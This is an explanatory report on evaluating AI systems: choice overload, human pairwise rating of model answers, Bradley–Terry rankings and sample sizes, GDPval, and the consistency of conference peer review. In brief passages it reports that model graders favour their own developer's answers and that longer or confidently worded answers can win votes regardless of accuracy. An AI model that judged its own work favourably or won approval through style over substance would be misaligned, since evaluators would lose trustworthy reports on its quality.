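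In *Information Load and Consumer Decision Making* (1982), Naresh Malhotra varied the number of options and the number of attributes separately to find the point at which people have too much information. He reported overload with ten or more options, or with fifteen or more attributes. A grid of six AI systems and twelve criteria falls below both thresholds, which is only mildly reassuring. People in the insurance experiments chose poorly with just four plans and a few attributes, so the thresholds aren't safe limits for every kind of choice.

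Researchers' scoring of overload is also open to criticism. A raw count of correct choices doesn't allow for guessing, so it can make overload look worse than it is. Consumer researchers often calculate the "best" option from how important each participant says each attribute is. If those statements are imprecise, a participant who chooses well may still not match the calculated answer, and each extra attribute adds another source of error.

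### Choosing in stages

An organisation may not want to shorten its list, since the best system could be among those it drops. Besedeš, Deck, Sarangi and Shor tested another solution in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices* (2015). They compared a single choice from a large set with two procedures that divide the set into smaller choices. Herwartz and Strumann (2024) cite this study in *Too many cooks could spoil the broth*, among others, for the claim that too many options weaken decisions.

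One procedure was a tournament. With sixteen options, it works as follows:

1. Divide the options at random into four groups of four.
2. Choose the best option in each group, and set it aside.
3. Choose the overall winner from the four group winners.

In the other procedure, the person keeps a current favourite. They choose one of four options, compare it with three new ones, and continue with each winner until all sixteen options have appeared. Both procedures take five choices, each from four options, so they involve the same number of comparisons.

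People made better decisions in the tournament than when they saw every option at once. Keeping a running favourite did not improve decisions, which Besedeš and colleagues attributed to status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an option one has already picked even when a better one appears. In a tournament, the group winners meet only in the final round, so none of them starts as the favourite.

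Even without status quo bias, keeping a running favourite gives people more chances to discard the best option than a tournament does. In a tournament of sixteen options, people have to pick the best one twice. With a running favourite, they have to pick it five times if it appears in the first group and once if it appears in the last, or about 3.1 times on average. If people make each choice correctly 80% of the time, they find the best option 64% of the time with the tournament and about 52% of the time with the running favourite.

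Tournaments help only if people are fairly good at the small choices. Barnes and colleagues' trainees were right 67.3% of the time with three plans. If they split nine plans into three groups and were as accurate in both rounds, they would find the cheapest about 45% of the time (0.673²), compared with 32.8% when they saw all nine at once. Johnson and colleagues' participants were right only 42% of the time with four plans. Two rounds at that accuracy would give 18%, below the 21% they managed with eight plans at once. These estimates are too high if the final round is harder, which it could well be when the remaining options are all good.

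People may not choose the better procedure for themselves. Besedeš and colleagues found that participants' preferences among the procedures were negatively correlated with how well they performed. A manager who lets each reviewer decide how to work through a shortlist could therefore get worse decisions.

The health insurance marketplace in Massachusetts staged the choice differently. Until late 2009, it showed buyers 25 plans from six insurers at once. After that, it asked them to choose one of three levels of cover first, then showed only six standardised plans within that level. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Ericson and Starc which found that buyers became more sensitive to price, and that some insurers' market shares changed by a factor of two. This doesn't show that buyers chose more accurately, and standardising the plans may have mattered more than the stages.

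### From insurance plans to AI systems

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with no experience of the task. They read a short table once and made a hypothetical choice for little or no reward. A procurement team may have weeks, specialist knowledge and colleagues who check its work, so the percentages don't predict how often it will choose the wrong AI system. Its members are probably more like the MBA students with spreadsheets than the general public, but even those students were wrong 15% of the time.

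The decision aids should apply to AI reviews better than the percentages do. A spreadsheet that calculates a weighted total does the same job as the insurance calculator, if reviewers understand and accept the weights. Reviewers can also do an initial screening and then compare the systems that pass in small groups, without treating the current supplier or the first good candidate as the one to beat.

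The largest difference is that the insurance experiments gave people exact costs, so they could find the best plan by arithmetic. An AI system's accuracy score is an estimate, often from tests that differ from the work the organisation needs done. If System A in the example should score 7 for accuracy instead of 9, its total falls from 7.7 to 6.7 and System B becomes the best choice. A spreadsheet can't detect that error because it can't check whether people scored A's answers correctly.

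## Human raters comparing answers from language models

Someone usually has to read a system's answers before an organisation can score its accuracy or helpfulness. Developers also use this kind of judgement to train language models and rank them against competitors. Raters often disagree about which answer is better, so finding the better of two similar systems can take hundreds of comparisons. One person could make them in a few days if the answers are short, but might need most of a year if each answer is a piece of professional work.

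### Four ways to judge an answer

Raters can score one answer, choose between two, rank a set, or pick the best and worst of a set.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), fifteen Korean speakers scored answers from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a rubric (written scoring rules) and an example of an answer worth 5. Two raters scored each answer, and they gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. They differed by one point in 30.7% of cases and by more in about 17%. Raters agreed most about the worst answers, so scores may identify bad answers more reliably than they separate good ones.

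Many studies that ask raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt also allow a tie, or ask whether the preference is strong or slight. Best-worst scaling asks only for the best and worst items, usually out of four. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) notes that these two picks give the order within five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered.

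Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used rankings to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model designed to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Ranking saves a lot of reading, since a contractor can rank nine answers by reading each one once, whereas judging the same 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers.

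However, 36 pairs from one ranking provide less information than 36 separate judgements, because a contractor who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the pairs wrong. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a second model to predict the contractors' preferences. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model fitted the training examples too closely, so they treated the pairs from each prompt as one unit.

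The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their paid raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Some comparisons in that project involved four answers, which makes agreement less likely.

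Public leaderboards have since settled on comparing two answers at a time. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose this format because it's hard to make thousands of strangers apply the same scoring rules. They had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024, and Arena reported more than five million votes in February 2026.

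Comparing answers in pairs also helps when raters become harder to please, which is the subject of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). If raters' standards rise between January and June, an unchanged model's scores will fall, but a rater who reads two answers together judges both by the same standard.

Arena no longer relies only on votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it launched a separate leaderboard in June 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. This leaderboard measures how people behave, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again.

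### What the format changes

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats on the same translations. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in every format, so differences between raters can't explain the results. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

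| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, marking errors | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two translations, marking errors | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Two translations, choosing the better | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Showing two translations together raised agreement a little, and raised it most when the translators also marked errors. It also made the translators much more consistent. When both translations contained the same error, they marked the same passage in both 68% of the time with the Chinese texts side by side, and 27% of the time when they saw them separately.

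Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. They suspect choosing also creates more cognitive load, because the rater has to weigh accuracy against style without writing anything down. In both side-by-side formats, the translators agreed most on the shortest passages. All three formats ranked the systems consistently, so the cheapest may be enough for someone who needs a ranking but not a list of faults.

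Marking good and bad passages adds little time when the answers are long. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged how long raters spent on pairs of long answers about source documents. Raters took 419 seconds on average to choose the better answer. When they also marked passages and gave reasons, they took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. They had to read both answers carefully in either case, and that took most of the time.

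Comparing two items isn't necessarily faster than scoring one. Eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about ten seconds per judgement, and comparisons were not significantly faster. A comparison requires about twice as much reading, which can cancel out the time saved by an easier decision.

Another disadvantage of scores is that raters can use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied judgements of aesthetic quality, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one rater's judgements and 81% of another's. Unless every rater scores every system, a system could finish last because it got the strictest raters. In the study, the raters' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

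The evidence for best–worst scaling is mixed. In the 2017 experiment, which measured how positive or negative short terms were, three best–worst judgements per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term. But each best–worst judgement requires reading four terms, so this took twelve readings per term instead of ten. The extra reading hardly matters for a single word, but it would for a long answer. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that ratings on a continuous scale were more consistent than either best–worst judgements or ratings on a scale with a few fixed points.

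Similar answers are hard to judge in any format. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Raters also sometimes change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged 75 pairs in two separate sessions and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first called strong, but only 58.6% of the slight ones.

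### Ranking ten systems without judging every pair equally

A set of n systems forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems form 45 pairs, eleven form 55, and twenty form 190. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes pairwise comparison as better than scoring but impractical for human experts because the number of pairs grows so fast.

Leaderboards reduce the work with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every system i a strength βi and assumes that

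P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βi − βj))

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a stronger system wins more often as the gap in strength grows. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each gap is about 0.41. A is then about 0.81 above C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly. A computer can find the strengths that best fit all the votes, provided a chain of comparisons connects every system to every other.

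The model also adjusts for the strength of each system's opponents, so a system that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak rivals can rank below one that wins 50% against strong rivals.

A ranking can therefore be built from a small fraction of the possible pairs. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), seven comparisons per document were enough for a stable Bradley–Terry ranking. At that rate, 1,000 documents would need 3,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. However, the judge in that project was a language model, and a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. Arena chooses the pairs that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and these tend to be pairs of models of similar quality.

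Bradley–Terry gives each system only one strength, so it can't represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That could happen if one system is best at coding, another at summaries and a third at giving advice. Hospital staff whose questions differ from those of Arena's visitors might also prefer a different system.

### Why small differences take 780 comparisons

Suppose one system's answers are better than another's 55% of the time. If it wins 11 of 20 comparisons, the rater has learned almost nothing about which system is better, because a system no better than the other would win at least 11 about 41% of the time.

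To plan a larger test, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. The number of comparisons is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, which allows for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of comparisons needed falls quickly as the difference grows, from about 4,900 for a true win rate of 52% to about 190 for 60% and about 47 for 70%.

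Leading models are often this close. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that calculates the leaderboard, includes an example ranking of ten models. The first is 63 points ahead of the tenth, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it would beat the tenth 59% of the time. The models in fourth to eighth place are within nine points of one another, and their margins of error overlap.

Testing each of the 45 pairs separately would take 45 × 780 = 35,100 comparisons. Bradley–Terry can cut this to about 7,000 if its assumptions hold and the systems are close in strength. It estimates the difference between any two systems, A and B, from their direct comparisons and from how each compared with the other eight systems. Each of those eight systems provides an indirect comparison, which carries half as much information as the direct one because it combines two uncertain results. The total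 is 1 + 8 × ½ = 5 times the direct information, so 156 comparisons per pair provide as much information as 780 direct comparisons alone.

The number of comparisons needed could be much higher in practice, because raters make mistakes. If A gives the better answer to 55% of prompts, but raters recognise the better answer only 80% of the time, A gets 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of the votes, and the test takes about 2,200 comparisons. An 80% success rate isn't unusually low, since it gave 68% agreement in the earlier example of two independent reviewers.

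Ties also increase the number of pairs raters must read. In a small test reported in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. At that rate of ties, raters would have to read about 1,300 pairs to produce 780 clear preferences.

### Comparing professional work

Reading time grows in proportion to the length of the answers. Answers on Chatbot Arena averaged 269 tokens (words or parts of words) in January 2024, or roughly 200 words. At 240 words a minute, reading two of them takes 1.7 minutes, so reading 780 pairs takes 22 hours. If the answers were 2,000 words each, the reading alone would take 217 hours.

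OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers still larger pieces of work, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and sets of slides. Professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average, supplied the tasks, which often included reference files. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which.

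Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The first time an expert graded a task, grading it took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task. The table applies these times, and the shorter ones from the studies above, to the 780 comparisons. It also shows how clear a difference one reviewer could detect in a 35-hour week at the same error rates.

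| Material | Time per comparison | Hours for 780 comparisons | Comparisons in 35 hours | Win rate detectable in 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 10 seconds | 2 | 12,600 | 51% |
| Long answers about a document | 419 seconds | 91 | 300 | 58% |
| GDPval, at exactly one hour | 60 minutes | 780 | 35 | 73% |
| GDPval, first time on a task | 109 minutes | 1,417 | 19 | about 80% |

A reviewer of professional work could therefore spend a week comparing two systems and find a difference only if one was clearly better. At 109 minutes each, 780 comparisons would take one expert about 40 weeks. Ranking ten similar systems with 7,000 comparisons would take about seven years, which is unrealistic for a single reviewer. These times would fall if experts got faster with practice, or if they ranked several pieces of work at once and read the reference files only once.

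Patwardhan and colleagues spread the grading across many experts. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours if each one takes an hour. Because there are nine comparisons for each task, they provide less information than 1,980 independent ones.

Even with this much time and experience, the experts agreed only 71% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one expert chooses a winner and the other calls a tie, so guessing would score about 50%. Agreement was higher for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

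The researchers also asked new experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In 23% of those ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. About 29% rated it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that rated it catastrophic for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate doesn't show how serious a loss was, because a clumsy layout counts the same as dangerous advice. For a safety decision, raters also need to say whether each answer is acceptable.

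### Length, layout and other shortcuts

Even tired or hurried raters can easily see which answer is longer and neater, but checking the facts takes effort. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much such features influenced Arena votes. They added the difference in length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model, which let them attribute part of a win to style instead of the system's strength.

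They measured the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. This measure is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

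Voters may have been right to prefer longer answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go with quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning. If so, their correction would remove some of the credit that a model deserves. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers would have to lengthen randomly chosen answers without improving them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no bias towards longer answers in its data, so the effect may depend on the raters and the task.

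GDPval has a similar difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 got the best results of the models tested, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did so on accuracy. Good layout is part of professional work, but an organisation that mainly needs correct calculations could reasonably prefer GPT-5.

Several other things can influence a vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. In May 2026, when Arena started counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to.

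Raters can sometimes identify a model even when its name is hidden. GDPval removed names from files but left the text unchanged, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who favoured one developer could have recognised that developer's model.

A confident tone might also win votes, especially from people who can't check the facts, but it's harder to measure than length. Neither Li and colleagues nor Scale AI lists tone among the factors they correct for, so a model that states its mistakes confidently would keep any advantage it gains from doing so.

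These results don't directly show the effect of fatigue, because leaderboards don't record how tired voters are. Speed isn't a reliable sign of carelessness. In the 2019 study of dialogue systems, people who worked faster than average were more consistent in most of the formats. They may have been more skilled, or relied on a simple rule such as always choosing the longer answer, which is fast and perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

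### What rubrics and model graders add

A rubric directs raters' attention to the qualities that matter. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors score each answer from 1 to 7 overall and also respond to yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The separate questions make raters less likely to miss a serious fault in a polished answer.

One rater's list of faults is still likely to be incomplete, so combining several raters' judgements can help. When four of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately about which answer was better, but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark. They weren't asked to mark every fault, so this doesn't mean that they disagreed about the quality of those passages.

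Language models can now do some of the grading. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's margin over chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin (16 points compared with 21).

The grader, which used GPT-5, added errors of its own. It agreed less with the experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that language models favour their own answers. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts, and offer the grader as a cheaper substitute.

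Using several model graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), graders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared GDPval work using a rubric, and any two of them agreed 72% to 77% of the time. As with human reviewers, some of that agreement could come from a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Model graders seem most useful when one answer is clearly better. *ReFigBench* (2026) tested one on pairs of attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. The grader matched people's choices 72.4% of the time, more often than two people matched each other. It matched people 87% of the time when its scores for the two attempts differed by more than ten points, but did little better than guessing when they differed by less than two. *ReFigBench* therefore treats differences of less than two points as ties.

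An organisation could use the same approach to save its reviewers' time. The model grader would settle the clear cases, and people would judge the close ones and a random sample of the rest. They should make their judgements before seeing the grader's verdict, because automation bias could lead them to accept it without enough checking.

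## Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Like an evaluation report, a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference describes experiments and draws a conclusion from them, and the reviewer has to decide whether the conclusion follows. At a large conference, each reviewer reads several papers within a few weeks, scores them and lists their strengths and weaknesses. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice asked separate committees to judge the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

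### The same papers, two committees

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the test they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random, split the reviewers at random into two groups, and had both groups review every chosen paper. Each paper normally had at least three reviewers, plus an area chair who oversaw the reviews.

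The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the test with more papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The chairs duplicated a tenth of the submissions and sent the two copies of each to separate committees, without telling either committee about the experiment. The submitting authors knew about it and replied to each set of reviews separately.

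| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees agreed on most papers because each rejected most of them. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers and only one accepted another 203, so on average a committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees deciding at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have rejected about 77%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

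The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if opposite decisions count as agreement when a committee marked its decision as borderline. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the researchers counted these as agreements. Excluding them raises the original rate to 26.6%. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

### Weak papers are easier to agree on

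NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or special mention. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, so they may be more subjective than scores. Even so, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference accepted fewer papers.

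Grant review shows a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, regardless of the reviewers' expertise. Scores differed more for the poorer applications, but a disagreement between "fair" and "deficient" doesn't affect the decision because neither rating would lead to funding.

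Reviewers can agree on a wrong decision, so Cortes and Lawrence also counted the 2014 papers' citations after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

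Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the results suggest that a small panel is more reliable at removing weak AI systems from a shortlist than at picking the best of several strong ones.

### What extra reviewers add

Averaging several scores reduces the influence of any one reviewer's opinion. Suppose each score combines the paper's quality, which all reviewers perceive in the same way, with an opinion specific to that reviewer. If quality accounts for a share r of the variation in single scores, the scores of two independent reviewers have a correlation of r. Averaging k reviewers keeps the quality part and divides the variation due to opinion by k. The share of variation in the average that comes from quality is its reliability, R:

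R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. R is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two independent panels of k reviewers. The table gives R for r = 0.3.

| Reviewers (k) | Reliability of the average (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

Going from one reviewer to three adds 0.26, while five more after that add 0.21.

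An r of 0.3 is realistic for NeurIPS. In 2021, the two committees' average first scores had a correlation of 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers per paper, the formula gives an r of about 0.31 for a single reviewer. The 2014 correlation of 0.55 gives about 0.29. Both estimates would be lower if there were more reviewers per paper.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher figure by another method. They split the variation in about 6,000 scores into three parts: 1.28 for the paper's quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's general strictness, and 1.27 for the reviewer's opinion of that paper. After correcting for strictness, quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation.

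If r were 0.5, three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.75. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated such a conference, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first accepted. The 2014 experiment found about 50%, which they considered within statistical error because the sample was small. But the 2021 experiment, with five times as many papers, also found about 50%, so an r of 0.5 is probably too high. Reviewers of the same paper might have influenced one another, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

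A panel of eight reviewers with r = 0.3 has a reliability of 0.77, close to the 0.75 in the simulation. Increasing the panel from three reviewers to eight might therefore raise the share of accepted papers that a second panel would also accept, but only from about half to slightly under two-thirds.

Agreement in grant review varies widely. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations (r or R in the formula) of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. The paper calls these "average rating" correlations, so they may describe the mean of several reviewers' ratings, in which case agreement between individual reviewers was even lower.

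By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants, even before they discussed the proposals. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally good.

Choosing different reviewers may not make scores much more reliable. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. They looked at factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and found that most had only a small effect on agreement. An organisation that wants more reliable scores may have to use more reviewers.

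### More opinions or more time for each

When reviewer hours are fixed, more reviews per report mean less time for each review. Suppose 20 reviewers have 12 hours each to assess 20 evaluation reports. The last column of the table shows how high r must be for a panel to match three reviewers whose r is 0.3.

| Reviewers per report | Reports per reviewer | Hours per review | r needed to match three reviewers at 0.3 |
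|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The average score of eight hurried reviewers is more reliable than that of three careful ones unless hurrying cuts r by more than half. A single reviewer with 12 hours would need an r of 0.56 to match three reviewers with four hours each, almost twice the r of one four-hour reviewer. If only the reliability of the average score matters, many quick reviews will often be better than a few careful ones.

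*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes grant panels at the American Institute of Biological Sciences in which a median of ten reviewers assessed each application. The panels evaluated an average of 25 applications over two days, or about 38 minutes for each if the days were eight hours long. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores were 0.3, the average of ten scores would have a reliability of 0.81.

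This reasoning fails when a serious fault takes a long time to find. Suppose a reviewer needs three hours to discover that a developer tested a different version of its model from the one it released. With 1.5 hours each, all eight reviewers will probably miss it, and they may all agree that the report is sound. For an audit, it could be better to give one or two people enough time to check the main argument and ask the others for quicker, independent opinions.

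### Do heavier loads make reviews worse?

Conferences have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML, another large conference, received roughly 25,000 in 2026. This estimate is based on *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 497 rejected papers made up about 2% of the total.

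However, the number of papers per NeurIPS reviewer has hardly changed. The last column of the table assumes three or four reviews per submission.

| NeurIPS | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Papers each reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.1 | 3.4–4.6 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | over 8,000 | about 1.1 | about 3.4–4.6 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 | 3.2–4.2 |

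The conference kept pace by recruiting more people, so reviewers had about the same load in 2014 and 2021. The similar results in those years therefore don't show whether a heavier load makes decisions worse. They do suggest that the conference could recruit over five times as many reviewers without making its decisions much less consistent, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

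Senior area chairs, who supervise the area chairs, oversee far more papers. There was one for every 96 submissions in 2021 and one for every 108 in 2025. The 2025 programme chairs checked many of the papers whose decisions didn't match their scores, but didn't have time to check them all.

Those chairs believe that growth makes reviews less reliable. They say they had to appoint more first-time area chairs, and that existing reviewers may not know enough about new topics. They also noticed some reviewers raising their scores just to end long discussions with authors, while remaining silent or critical in private, and they attribute this to fatigue. These are informed opinions, but the chairs didn't measure how review quality changed with the number of papers.

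Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the 2014 deadline were shorter, with higher scores and lower stated confidence. But reviewers can be late without having a heavy load, and those who submit late may be less careful to begin with. The experiment was also too small to show whether late reviews made the committees agree less. To measure the effect of load, a conference could randomly assign some reviewers three papers and others six, then compare their reviews.

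Organisers can also limit the number of papers, which reduces the number of items in the workload formula, or make more people review them, which increases the hours available. For its 2027 conference, ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, limited each author to 20 submissions, or one if the author had never published at a major conference in the field. In 2026, ICML required anyone named on four or more submissions to review unless they obtained an exemption.

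### Automated feedback at ICLR

Language models could help reviewers produce better work in the same time. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that commented on reviews and tested it at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions. Their randomised trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, covered 44,831 reviews and is the largest such experiment so far.

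The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system checked it for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Two language models wrote comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

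Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, often because they were already good. With those included, the update rate in the selected group was at least 22%, still more than twice the control group's rate.

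The changes were small on average. Selected reviews grew by 21 words and the others by seven. Reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving feedback added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the feedback. Authors wrote slightly longer replies to the selected reviews. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

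Thakkar and colleagues picked 100 reviews from those in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggested changes. Overall, reviewers adopted only about 18% of suggestions. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of the 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

The trial didn't measure whether reviewers judged the papers more accurately. The system mostly asked reviewers to make their existing criticisms more specific. It rarely pointed out a misunderstanding, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The system also gave reviewers extra work, so the trial provides no evidence that such a tool lets one person review more papers.

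NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that should provide more evidence about review quality. Reviewers work without help on some papers, and on others they either chat freely with a language model or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. These ratings will be opinions, so they may not reveal errors that both the reviewers and the area chairs miss.

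### AI reviewers find many of the same faults

An AI system can also write a whole review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, had AI reviewers assess all 22,977 main-track submissions in 2026. To study what such reviews contain, Kim, Yoon and colleagues collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with new reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open the papers' supplementary files and code, and each made at most five criticisms.

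The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists in the relevant fields then judged whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
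| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

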